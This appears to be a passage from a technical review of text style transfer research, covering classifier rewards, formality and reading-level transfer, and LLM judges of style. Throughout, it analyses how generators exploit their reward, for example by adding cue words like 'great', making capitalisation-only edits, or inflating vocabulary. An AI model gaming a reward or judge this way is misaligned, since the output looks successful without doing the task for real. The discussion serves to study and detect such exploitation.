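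Pretraining accounts for much of the improvement. The absence of a classifier reward can't explain all of it, because the two earlier systems in the table don't rely on one either. When Krishna and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with networks trained from scratch, the joint score on GYAFC fell from 45.5 to 23.1, close to the earlier systems. Similarity dropped from 72.5 to 43.8, but accuracy rose to 84.6%, so the most accurate version they tested was also the worst at keeping the content. The nearest comparison with a classifier reward is DualRL, which scored 21.7 on the Family & Relationships sentences, against 38.7 for STRAP, but DualRL did not start from a pretrained language model.

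Skipping the paraphrasing step in a trained system and feeding the source directly to the target-style model cut accuracy on GYAFC from 67.7% to 27.5%, because the output stayed close to the source. But paraphrasing does not remove all of the style. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish eleven styles, from tweets to the Bible, and its accuracy fell from 88.9% on original sentences to 42.5% on paraphrased ones. A new classifier trained on paraphrased sentences reached 65.8%. The first classifier's low accuracy therefore made paraphrasing seem to remove more style than it did. Subramanian and colleagues found the same problem with the encoders they examined.

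STRAP has no reward to exploit, but it also loses content. It shortened "The machine itself is made of little straws of carbon" to "Machine made of straw" because the paraphraser dropped the carbon. When imitating Shakespeare, it moved a course from a place called Ray Hubbard to "the house of the Dukedom". Since a good paraphrase keeps the opinion in the original, the method can't turn complaints into praise.

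### How well the measures match people

Pang and Gimpel's separate measures agreed well with human ratings on outputs from their own models. Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, repeated the exercise with outputs from newer systems, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral and fine-tuned versions of BART. They covered sentiment transfer in English, Hindi and Bengali, and the removal of toxic language in English and Hindi. They also asked two language models, GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, to rate the outputs. These are the correlations with human ratings for English sentiment transfer, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

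| Quality | Older measure | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Classifier accuracy: 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Content | BLEU with the source: 0.24; embedding similarity: 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Fluency | GPT-2 perplexity: 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Overall | Geometric mean of the best older measures: 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.08 |

The older measures do much worse here than in Pang and Gimpel's tests, especially perplexity. This may be partly because modern systems rarely write broken sentences, so perplexity has little to detect. Earth Mover's Distance, which Mir and colleagues recommended for measuring how far the style has shifted, has a correlation of only 0.27. For removing toxic language, the combined older measures have a correlation of −0.04 with overall human ratings, compared with 0.65 for GPT-4.

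GPT-4 is clearly the best judge of style and overall quality. On content, embedding similarity has a higher linear correlation with human ratings than GPT-4 does (0.54 against 0.42), but GPT-4 has a higher rank correlation (0.36 against 0.27). Llama's poor results show that instructions alone do not make a language model a good judge.

Pauli and colleagues suspected that similarity measures appear to judge content well because of the sentences researchers test them on. In typical system outputs, the sentences that keep the content also stay close to the source's wording. To separate these two properties, they built 500 outputs. For each source, one output changes the style heavily but keeps the content, while the other stays closer to the source but contains a deliberate error. For the headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", the faithful output is "The Great Presidents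 of China and Brazilian strengthen important ties over lunch". In the faulty one, the president of China enjoys lunches with "the Brazilian first lady".

| Measure of content | Correlation with people, five sets of system outputs (average) | Correlation with people, constructed test |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU with the source | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 |
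| Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

BERTScore compares two sentences word by word, using vectors from the pretrained network BERT. It was the best measure on ordinary outputs and nearly useless on the constructed ones. On the sentiment examples, BLEU's correlation was −0.82, so it scored the output with the error higher almost every time. Pauli and colleagues chose the sentences to produce this kind of conflict, and ordinary outputs contain much less of it. But training moves a generator towards sentences that score well, and the "great" at the front of Yelp reviews shows that this can produce such conflicts without anyone choosing the sentences.

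The judge does better because its prompt names the intended style change, so it can excuse the words that the change requires. Pauli and colleagues built the same idea into a measure that works with a smaller model. For an output of $n$ words, they calculate

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\max\left(p_i^{\text{style}},\,p_i^{\text{paraphrase}},\,p_i^{\text{repeat}}\right)$$

where each $p_i$ is the probability that the language model gives to word $i$ after an instruction to rewrite the source in the target style, to paraphrase it, or to repeat it. A word lowers the score only if it is unlikely under all three instructions, as the "first lady" should be. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the measure reached 0.57 on the constructed test, but its correlation on the sentiment examples was close to zero (0.09).

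*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) studied the related task of writing text to match a given style. It found that word-overlap measures were good at telling styles apart, contrary to earlier findings on style transfer. It suggests that longer texts contain more of the word sequences that reveal a style than single sentences do. Changing the prompts for language-model judges gave inconsistent improvements.

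*Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.858 between a language-model judge's scores and human scores for how well generated text matched a requested style. The correlation uses average scores for five models and four styles, so it is based on at most 20 pairs of numbers. Averaging cancels many of the judge's errors on single sentences, but a reward scores one sentence at a time, so those errors remain.

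## Classifier rewards on top of supervised training: formality and graded intensity

When sentence pairs exist, a generator can learn the task from them first, so the classifier reward only has to adjust a model that already works. GYAFC supplies human-written pairs for formality. For other styles, a large language model can write the pairs.

Supervised training of this kind seems to limit exploitation, at least the crude kind that put "great" in front of Yelp sentences. Milder exploitation is harder to rule out, because in most of these systems the same classifier both trains the generator and scores its outputs.

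### Rewards for formality transfer

Sancheti, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Rewards Framework for Text Style Transfer*, started with a network that learns from GYAFC pairs and can copy words from its input. After ten epochs of ordinary training, they added two losses:

$$L_{cp}=\left(\text{BLEU}(y')-\text{BLEU}(y^s)\right)\log p(y^s\mid x) \qquad\qquad L_{ts}=-\log s(y')$$

Here $y'$ is the greedy output, $y^s$ is an output sampled from the model, and $s(y')$ is a classifier's probability for the target style. BLEU compares each output with the human rewrite, so copying the source earns nothing extra by itself. If the sampled sentence beats the greedy one, the bracket is negative, and lowering the loss makes the sampled sentence more probable. These are the results for making informal sentences formal:

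| Training | Accuracy | Reference BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 77.4% | 26.3 |
| Style loss added | 80.1% | 24.0 |
| BLEU loss added | 74.9% | 27.2 |
| Both added together | 77.2% | 25.9 |
| BLEU loss first, then style loss | 81.7% | 22.7 |
| Style loss first, then BLEU loss | 72.3% | 28.6 |

Each loss improves its own measure and hurts the other, and the one that comes last has more influence. Sancheti and colleagues chose the last version because it had the best combined score. Its accuracy is five points lower than that of the model trained only on pairs, but crowdworkers who compared 50 outputs preferred its style 89% of the time and its content 70% of the time.

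The accuracy figures come from the classifier that supplied the style loss, so that classifier's scores and the raters' judgments differ on which model writes more formally. Broken sentences may explain some of the difference. The model trained only on pairs rewrote a request to be told something as "When you find out please please please me know?", while the chosen version wrote "Please inform me if you find out." People probably took the first sentence as informal because it was garbled.

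Lai, Toral and Nissim (2021), in *Thank you BART! Rewarding Pre-Trained Models Improves Formality Style Transfer*, applied the same idea to pretrained models, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and BART with 139 million. Their style reward is the difference between a frozen classifier's probabilities for the target style $s_2$ and the source style $s_1$:

$$R_{cls}=\lambda_{cls}\left[p(s_2\mid y')-p(s_1\mid y')\right]$$

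The two probabilities sum to one, so with $\lambda_{cls}=1$, the value they used, the reward is $2p(s_2\mid y')-1$ and runs from −1 to 1. GPT-2 also earns a similar reward for the source sentence, because it is trained to generate the source and the rewrite as one sequence. The content reward is

$$R_{bleu}=\lambda_{bleu}\left[\text{BLEU}(y',y)-\text{BLEU}(y^s,y)\right]$$

where $y$ is the human rewrite and $\lambda_{bleu}=0.2$. Maximising this as printed would favour sampled sentences that are worse than the greedy one. It has the same form as Sancheti and colleagues' loss, so it presumably also works as a loss. Training adds these terms to the ordinary loss on the pairs and doesn't replace it.

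| Reward (Entertainment & Music) | GPT-2 accuracy | GPT-2 BLEU | BART accuracy | BART BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 54.9 | 78.4% | 57.8 |
| Style | 91.7% | 54.3 | 84.1% | 57.1 |
| BLEU | 82.2% | 54.6 | 77.7% | 57.6 |
| Both | 92.3% | 54.2 | 85.9% | 57.7 |

The BLEU reward makes almost no difference. Lai and colleagues think this is because the pretrained models already preserve content well. The style reward raises GPT-2's accuracy by almost ten points and lowers BLEU by less than one point, a much better trade-off than Sancheti and colleagues got. Results on Family & Relationships follow the same pattern.

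Lai and colleagues describe only one type of classifier, TextCNN, for both the reward and the evaluation, and mention no separate classifier for judging the output. TextCNN places 87.0% of the human rewrites for Entertainment & Music in the target style. GPT-2 with both rewards scores five points higher than the human rewrites, but on the kind of classifier it was trained against. They report no human ratings and call human evaluation the next natural step. The main evidence that the extra accuracy isn't exploitation is therefore the near-constant BLEU, which would hardly change after a small edit that affects only the classifier's score.

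### Why training on pairs restrains the reward

A simplified calculation shows what the ordinary loss does to an exploit. Fix one source sentence. Suppose human rewriters produce output $k$ with frequency $q_k$, the generator gives it probability $p_k$, and it earns reward $R_k$. Training on pairs plus a reward of weight $\lambda$ maximises

$$\sum_k q_k\log p_k+\lambda\sum_k p_k R_k$$

If the generator can choose every $p_k$ freely, subject to their summing to one, the best choice for outputs that people do write is

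$$p_k=\frac{q_k}{1-\lambda\,(R_k-\bar R)}$$

where $\bar R$ is the generator's average reward. An output that people never write has $q_k=0$, and its best probability is 0 as long as $\lambda(R_k-\bar R)$ stays below 1. Suppose four fifths of the outputs earn close to 1 and the rest close to −1, so that $\bar R=0.6$. With $\lambda=1$, no output can beat the average by more than 0.4. A trick that never appears in the human rewrites then dies out, while one that appears in 10% of them can grow to about 17%.

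The protection depends on a modest, bounded reward. At $\lambda=10$, beating the average by just over 0.1 would be enough to sustain an exploit. The protection is also weaker for sources on which the generator nearly always fails, because $\bar R$ is then close to −1 and a successful exploit beats the average by more. A real network also can't set each probability separately, and what it learns on one sentence carries over to others.

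Still, the calculation fits the results. When Lai and colleagues cut the training data to 10% of the pairs, the style reward raised BART's accuracy from 77.6% to 88.2% and lowered BLEU only from 54.7 to 53.9. About 5,000 pairs were apparently enough to keep the generator on the task. Pretraining isn't essential for this, since adding the style reward to a recurrent network trained from scratch on all the pairs also left BLEU nearly unchanged (40.3 without it, 39.9 with it), though accuracy didn't improve.

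Training on sentence pairs doesn't by itself guarantee good rewrites. The same recurrent network reached 88.6% accuracy and a BLEU of 23.1 when trained on a tenth of the pairs, compared with 80.4% and 40.3 when trained on all of them. Even without a classifier reward, it had learned what formal and informal sentences look like before it learned to keep the content, much like the cross-aligned autoencoder after half an epoch.

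The quality of the pairs may also matter, since Liu and Chen's BART began appending stock phrases even though it had first learned from artificial pairs. But their experiment differs from Lai and colleagues' in too many ways to say that the pairs were the reason. A clean test would train the same generator on the same reward, with and without the pairs. The closest is DualRL's ablation, in which supervised steps on real sentences largely prevented the "great and great service" rewrites.

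### Capital letters and punctuation

By the same calculation, a reward can amplify shortcuts that human rewriters do take. In formality transfer, the obvious candidates are capital letters and punctuation, because informal forum posts often omit them and formal rewrites restore them.

Formality classifiers rely on punctuation and capitalization. According to the model card for s-nlp's *roberta-base-formality-ranker*, which was trained on GYAFC and a second formality corpus, the classifier is "over-reliant" on them without extra training data. The developers therefore added copies of the training sentences with changed case or missing punctuation. Even so, its accuracy on GYAFC falls from 90.9% to 82.2% when the test sentences are in lower case without punctuation. The card gives no figure for a version trained without the extra data, whose accuracy would presumably fall further.

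At least one of the outputs Lai and colleagues printed benefits from this. The source began "i say omarion.he has the hair clothes and body,a triple deal". GPT-2, trained with both rewards, wrote "I say Omarion. He has the hair clothes and body, a triple deal", which changes only capitals and spacing. Their classifier gave it a confidence of 1.000 for formal style. The larger BART model's output, which began "I would say Omarion" and put commas in the list, also scored 1.000, so the classifier reward does not favor it over GPT-2's. The human rewriters changed more, with one writing "My choice is Omarion".

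The classifier gave a higher score to an output that left out half of the source's message. The source was "I suggest avoiding hot dogs, and not watching this movie with your little sister." GPT-2 wrote "don't watch this movie with your little sister." and scored 1.000, while BART kept the advice about hot dogs and scored 0.925.

These are single examples, and two identical scores don't show that the reward caused the minimal edit. An earlier system in Lai and colleagues' comparison produced the same Omarion sentence. One could easily test how common the problem is by lowercasing every output, removing its punctuation and measuring accuracy again, as the deletion test did for the first word on Yelp. Lai and colleagues do not report such a test.

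Correcting capitalization may not be exploitation, though, since it is part of what makes a sentence formal and GYAFC's human rewriters made this kind of edit too. In *Casual as an Anchor*, Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026) argue that the fault lies in the labels. They found that a conventional formality classifier accepted 91.1% of the roughly 100,000 sentences labelled formal in GYAFC. When they asked GPT-4o to judge a sample of 1,000 by stricter criteria, such as hedging, nouns in place of verbs, and passive constructions, it accepted 98.

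Yu and colleagues conclude that the human rewrites mostly remove signs of informality, and that models trained on them learn a "pseudo-formal" style. On this view, a classifier reward trained on the same labels can't correct the problem, because the classifier learns the same notion of formality.

The 9.8% depends heavily on what counts as formal. One of their examples of formal style is "It appears that an unexpected event occurred, the nature of which remains unclear", and few people would want a forum answer rewritten like that. Most of the gain from their new data seems to come from training on text that meets this stricter definition, rather than from their three-level scale of informal, casual and formal. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1-nano on the new data gave an F1 score of 0.88 for making text formal, compared with 0.06 for GYAFC, but direct rewrites by GPT-4o, without the casual stage, gave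 0.83.

### Star ratings and reading levels

Gu and colleagues have no human pairs, so they asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite Yelp reviews at each of five star ratings and news summaries at each of four reading levels. A style classifier checked every rewrite, and GPT-4o-mini tried up to ten times to satisfy it. They fine-tuned Flan-T5, a language model with 783 million parameters, on the accepted pairs and then trained it by reinforcement learning on

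$$R=0.5\,R_{sent}+0.3\,R_{lex}+0.2\,R_{cons}$$

For reviews, $R_{sent}$ is the classifier's probability for the requested rating. For reading levels, it depends on the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is higher for easier text:

$$F=206.835-1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

$R_{sent}$ is 1 when $F$ equals the target and falls off along a bell curve on both sides. $R_{lex}$ rewards vocabulary typical of the target level. It computes the cosine similarity between the output's weighted word frequencies and those of each level, then turns the similarities into a probability with a temperature of 0.01. At that temperature, a level whose similarity is only 0.02 higher than another's is about seven times as probable, so a few characteristic words can decide the reward. $R_{cons}$ matches each output word to the closest source word and averages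 the similarities of their embeddings.

The table gives averages over all levels. Overlap is ROUGE-L, the length of the longest word sequence that the output and source share (gaps allowed), as a percentage of the output's length.

| System | Reading-level error | Overlap (summaries) | Star error | Overlap (reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, simple prompt | 15.44 | 59.31 | 0.306 | 47.57 |
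| Fine-tuned on pairs | 8.81 | 60.54 | 0.223 | 45.18 |
| Then $R_{sent}$ and $R_{cons}$ | 6.39 | 59.02 | 0.219 | 48.15 |
| Then $R_{lex}$ and $R_{cons}$ | 5.55 | 56.97 | 0.220 | 47.97 |
| Then all three | 5.86 | 58.30 | 0.219 | 47.80 |

Most of the improvement on reviews comes from fine-tuning on the pairs. Adding the rewards lowers the star error by less than 0.005, and the full reward may not lower it at all. The table gives an error of 0.0374 for the full reward's five-star rewrites, but their average of 4.9374 stars is 0.0626 from the target. If the average is right and the error is a misprint, the full reward's overall error is 0.2237, slightly worse than the 0.2234 for fine-tuning alone.

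The rewards do more for reading levels. The version that never received the Flesch score as a reward had the lowest error, 5.55, so the generator didn't achieve this by optimising the formula directly. But vocabulary and the formula are closely linked, since long words raise the syllable count. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, changing "tests" to "experiments", "get" to "obtain" and "correct" to "precise" lowers a sentence's score from 66 to 33, which moves it from middle school past high school to college level. A reader who can follow the first version would have little trouble with the second.

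Both error measures also let mistakes cancel out, because Gu and colleagues measure the distance between the average output score and the target, not the average distance of each output from the target. If half the texts meant for high school scored 30 and half scored 70, the error would be 0 against the target of 50. In the review results with the full reward, the classifier gave five stars to 1,916 of about 5,000 reviews intended to have four. The average distance from the target must therefore be at least 0.38 stars, but Gu and colleagues report 0.146. The average reading-level scores did move towards their targets, however, from 74 to 80 for elementary-school texts (target 90) and from 32 to 26 for college texts (target 20).

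Gu and colleagues' primary metric, H-Re, is weaker evidence. It is the equal-weight average of $R_{sent}$ and $R_{lex}$, which is the training reward without its content term. Fine-tuning followed by the best reward combination scores 0.38 on reading levels, against 0.34 for fine-tuning alone, and 0.45 against 0.43 on reviews. A generator trained to raise these two quantities should raise their average, whether it writes better or exploits them.

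Gu and colleagues use DistilBERT classifiers fine-tuned on reviews both to reward the generator and to evaluate its star ratings, and they do not describe two separate ones. A style classifier also chose which of GPT-4o-mini's rewrites the generator learned from. Any bias in that classifier could therefore affect the training data, the reward and the evaluation, and no human raters checked the outputs for it.

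Another reason to expect cue words is that Gu and colleagues' prompt told GPT-4o-mini to use words like "amazing" or "outstanding" for five stars and "terrible" or "awful" for one. These four words also top their printed vocabulary lists for the highest and lowest ratings. Fine-tuning taught the generator to use these words, and the vocabulary reward then reinforced them. By the calculation above, a reward can amplify such words. The simple prompt for the GPT-4o-mini baseline did not suggest any words, so the comparison with it also understates what that model can do.

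Unlike Lai and colleagues, Gu and colleagues don't mention keeping the loss on pairs during reinforcement learning. Their settings instead penalise divergence from the fine-tuned model. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the ideal generator gives an output the probability

$$p_k\propto p^{0}_k\,e^{R_k/\beta}$$

where $p^0_k$ is its probability under the fine-tuned model. At their starting weight of 0.05, an output whose reward is 0.2 higher becomes $e^{4}\approx 55$ times as likely relative to the others. This is a loose restraint, although their target for the divergence may tighten it during training. The small gains on reviews suggest that training stopped well short of this optimum, which limits both what the rewards could improve and what the generator could exploit.

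It is unclear how well the summaries preserved content. Their overlap score fell from 60.54 to 56.97 for the version with the lowest reading-level error, and from 55.22 to 49.99 for that version's college-level texts. Gu and colleagues answer that overlap falls whenever the wording changes, which is fair, since their task requires rewording. But they report no other measure of content, and they didn't train a version without $R_{cons}$, so its effect is unknown.

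The one review that the paper prints at all four reading levels changes some small facts. The source recommends ordering a pitcher of beer, while the college-level version says "it is imperative to reserve a pitcher of lager". That version also uses the phrase "a remarkable level" twice in two sentences. Using a long word where a short one would do is the reading-level equivalent of inserting "great" in sentiment transfer, but it's impossible to tell from one review how often this happens.

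### A style judge built to ignore topic

On Amazon, the classifier treated the product as a sign of the opinion because the labels didn't separate the two. Classifiers of authorial style can make a similar error, such as identifying Mark Twain by mentions of rivers and rafts. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this shortcut before using a style model as a reward. Their language model, which has 8 billion parameters, receives a plot and a passage from a novel by Twain, Austen, Dickens or Hardy, and writes a story of 1,200 to 1,500 words in that author's style rather than rewriting an existing text.

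Their judge scores how similar two passages are in style. They trained it on 978 books by 489 authors from Project Gutenberg, a library of free electronic texts, and took three precautions:

- Both passages in a training pair come from the same subject category, such as adventure stories, so the category alone can't reveal whether the author is the same.
- Pairs by the same author come from different books, which rules out matching one plot with itself.
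- The authors in the test data don't appear in the training data, so the judge can't succeed by memorising them.

They also wanted scores that rise gradually as an imitation improves. To get intermediate examples, they deleted between 10% and 90% of the sentences in a passage and had another language model fill the gaps. If the shares replaced in two passages are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the training label is $\left((1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)\right)^2$, rounded to the nearest tenth. The label is 0.7 when 30% of each passage is replaced and 0.3 when half is. Pairs by the same author get labels above 0.5, and pairs by different authors get labels below it.

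Before this training, the best judge's average similarity was only 0.057 higher for passages by the same author than for passages by different authors. Afterwards the gap was 0.406 in the main results, though the appendix figures for separate passage lengths average about 0.28. By either measure, the judge had learned to distinguish authors within a subject much better than a general-purpose embedding model can.

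The precautions probably don't remove every shortcut. Books by one author in one category can still share a setting or characters, as Twain's novels about Tom Sawyer and Huckleberry Finn do. The judge began as a model for finding texts with similar meaning, and the paper concedes that the judge may still respond to shared words and subject matter. During reinforcement learning it compares each story with a passage from the target novel, so borrowing the novel's vocabulary could raise the reward.

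The reward weights the style score at 0.6, another language model's rating of the story (mainly for plot and basic writing quality) at 0.3, and a check on length and the closing words "THE END" at 0.1. Training uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which generates several stories for each prompt and compares each story's reward with those of the others.

| Target author | Trained 8-billion-parameter model | GPT-oss-120B, not trained on the reward |
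|---|---|---|
| Austen | 0.984 | 0.521 |
| Twain | 0.962 | 0.663 |
| Hardy | 0.819 | 0.511 |
| Dickens | 0.807 | 0.370 |

These scores come from the judge that supplied the reward, and the paper reports no human ratings. Austen's 0.984 is close to 1, which the study sets at the 75th percentile for pairs of real passages by the same author. The model could be imitating Austen very well, or it could have learned what the judge rewards. Hardy and Dickens scored lower, which the paper attributes to features the model struggles to reproduce, such as Hardy's dialect and the French in *A Tale of Two Cities*. The paper also warns that training on only 50 plots can encourage repeated high-reward structures, such as similar openings, but doesn't count them. Repeated openings are easy to look for and would be the long-form counterpart of the first-word trick on Yelp.

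Neither this study nor Gu and colleagues' tested whether the generator had exploited its classifier or judge, and there seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 dedicated to this question for large language models in style transfer. Researchers could run one on existing outputs by removing the words on Gu and colleagues' vocabulary lists from the rewritten reviews and scoring the remaining text with a classifier trained on different reviews. This would show how much of the rating depends on those words.
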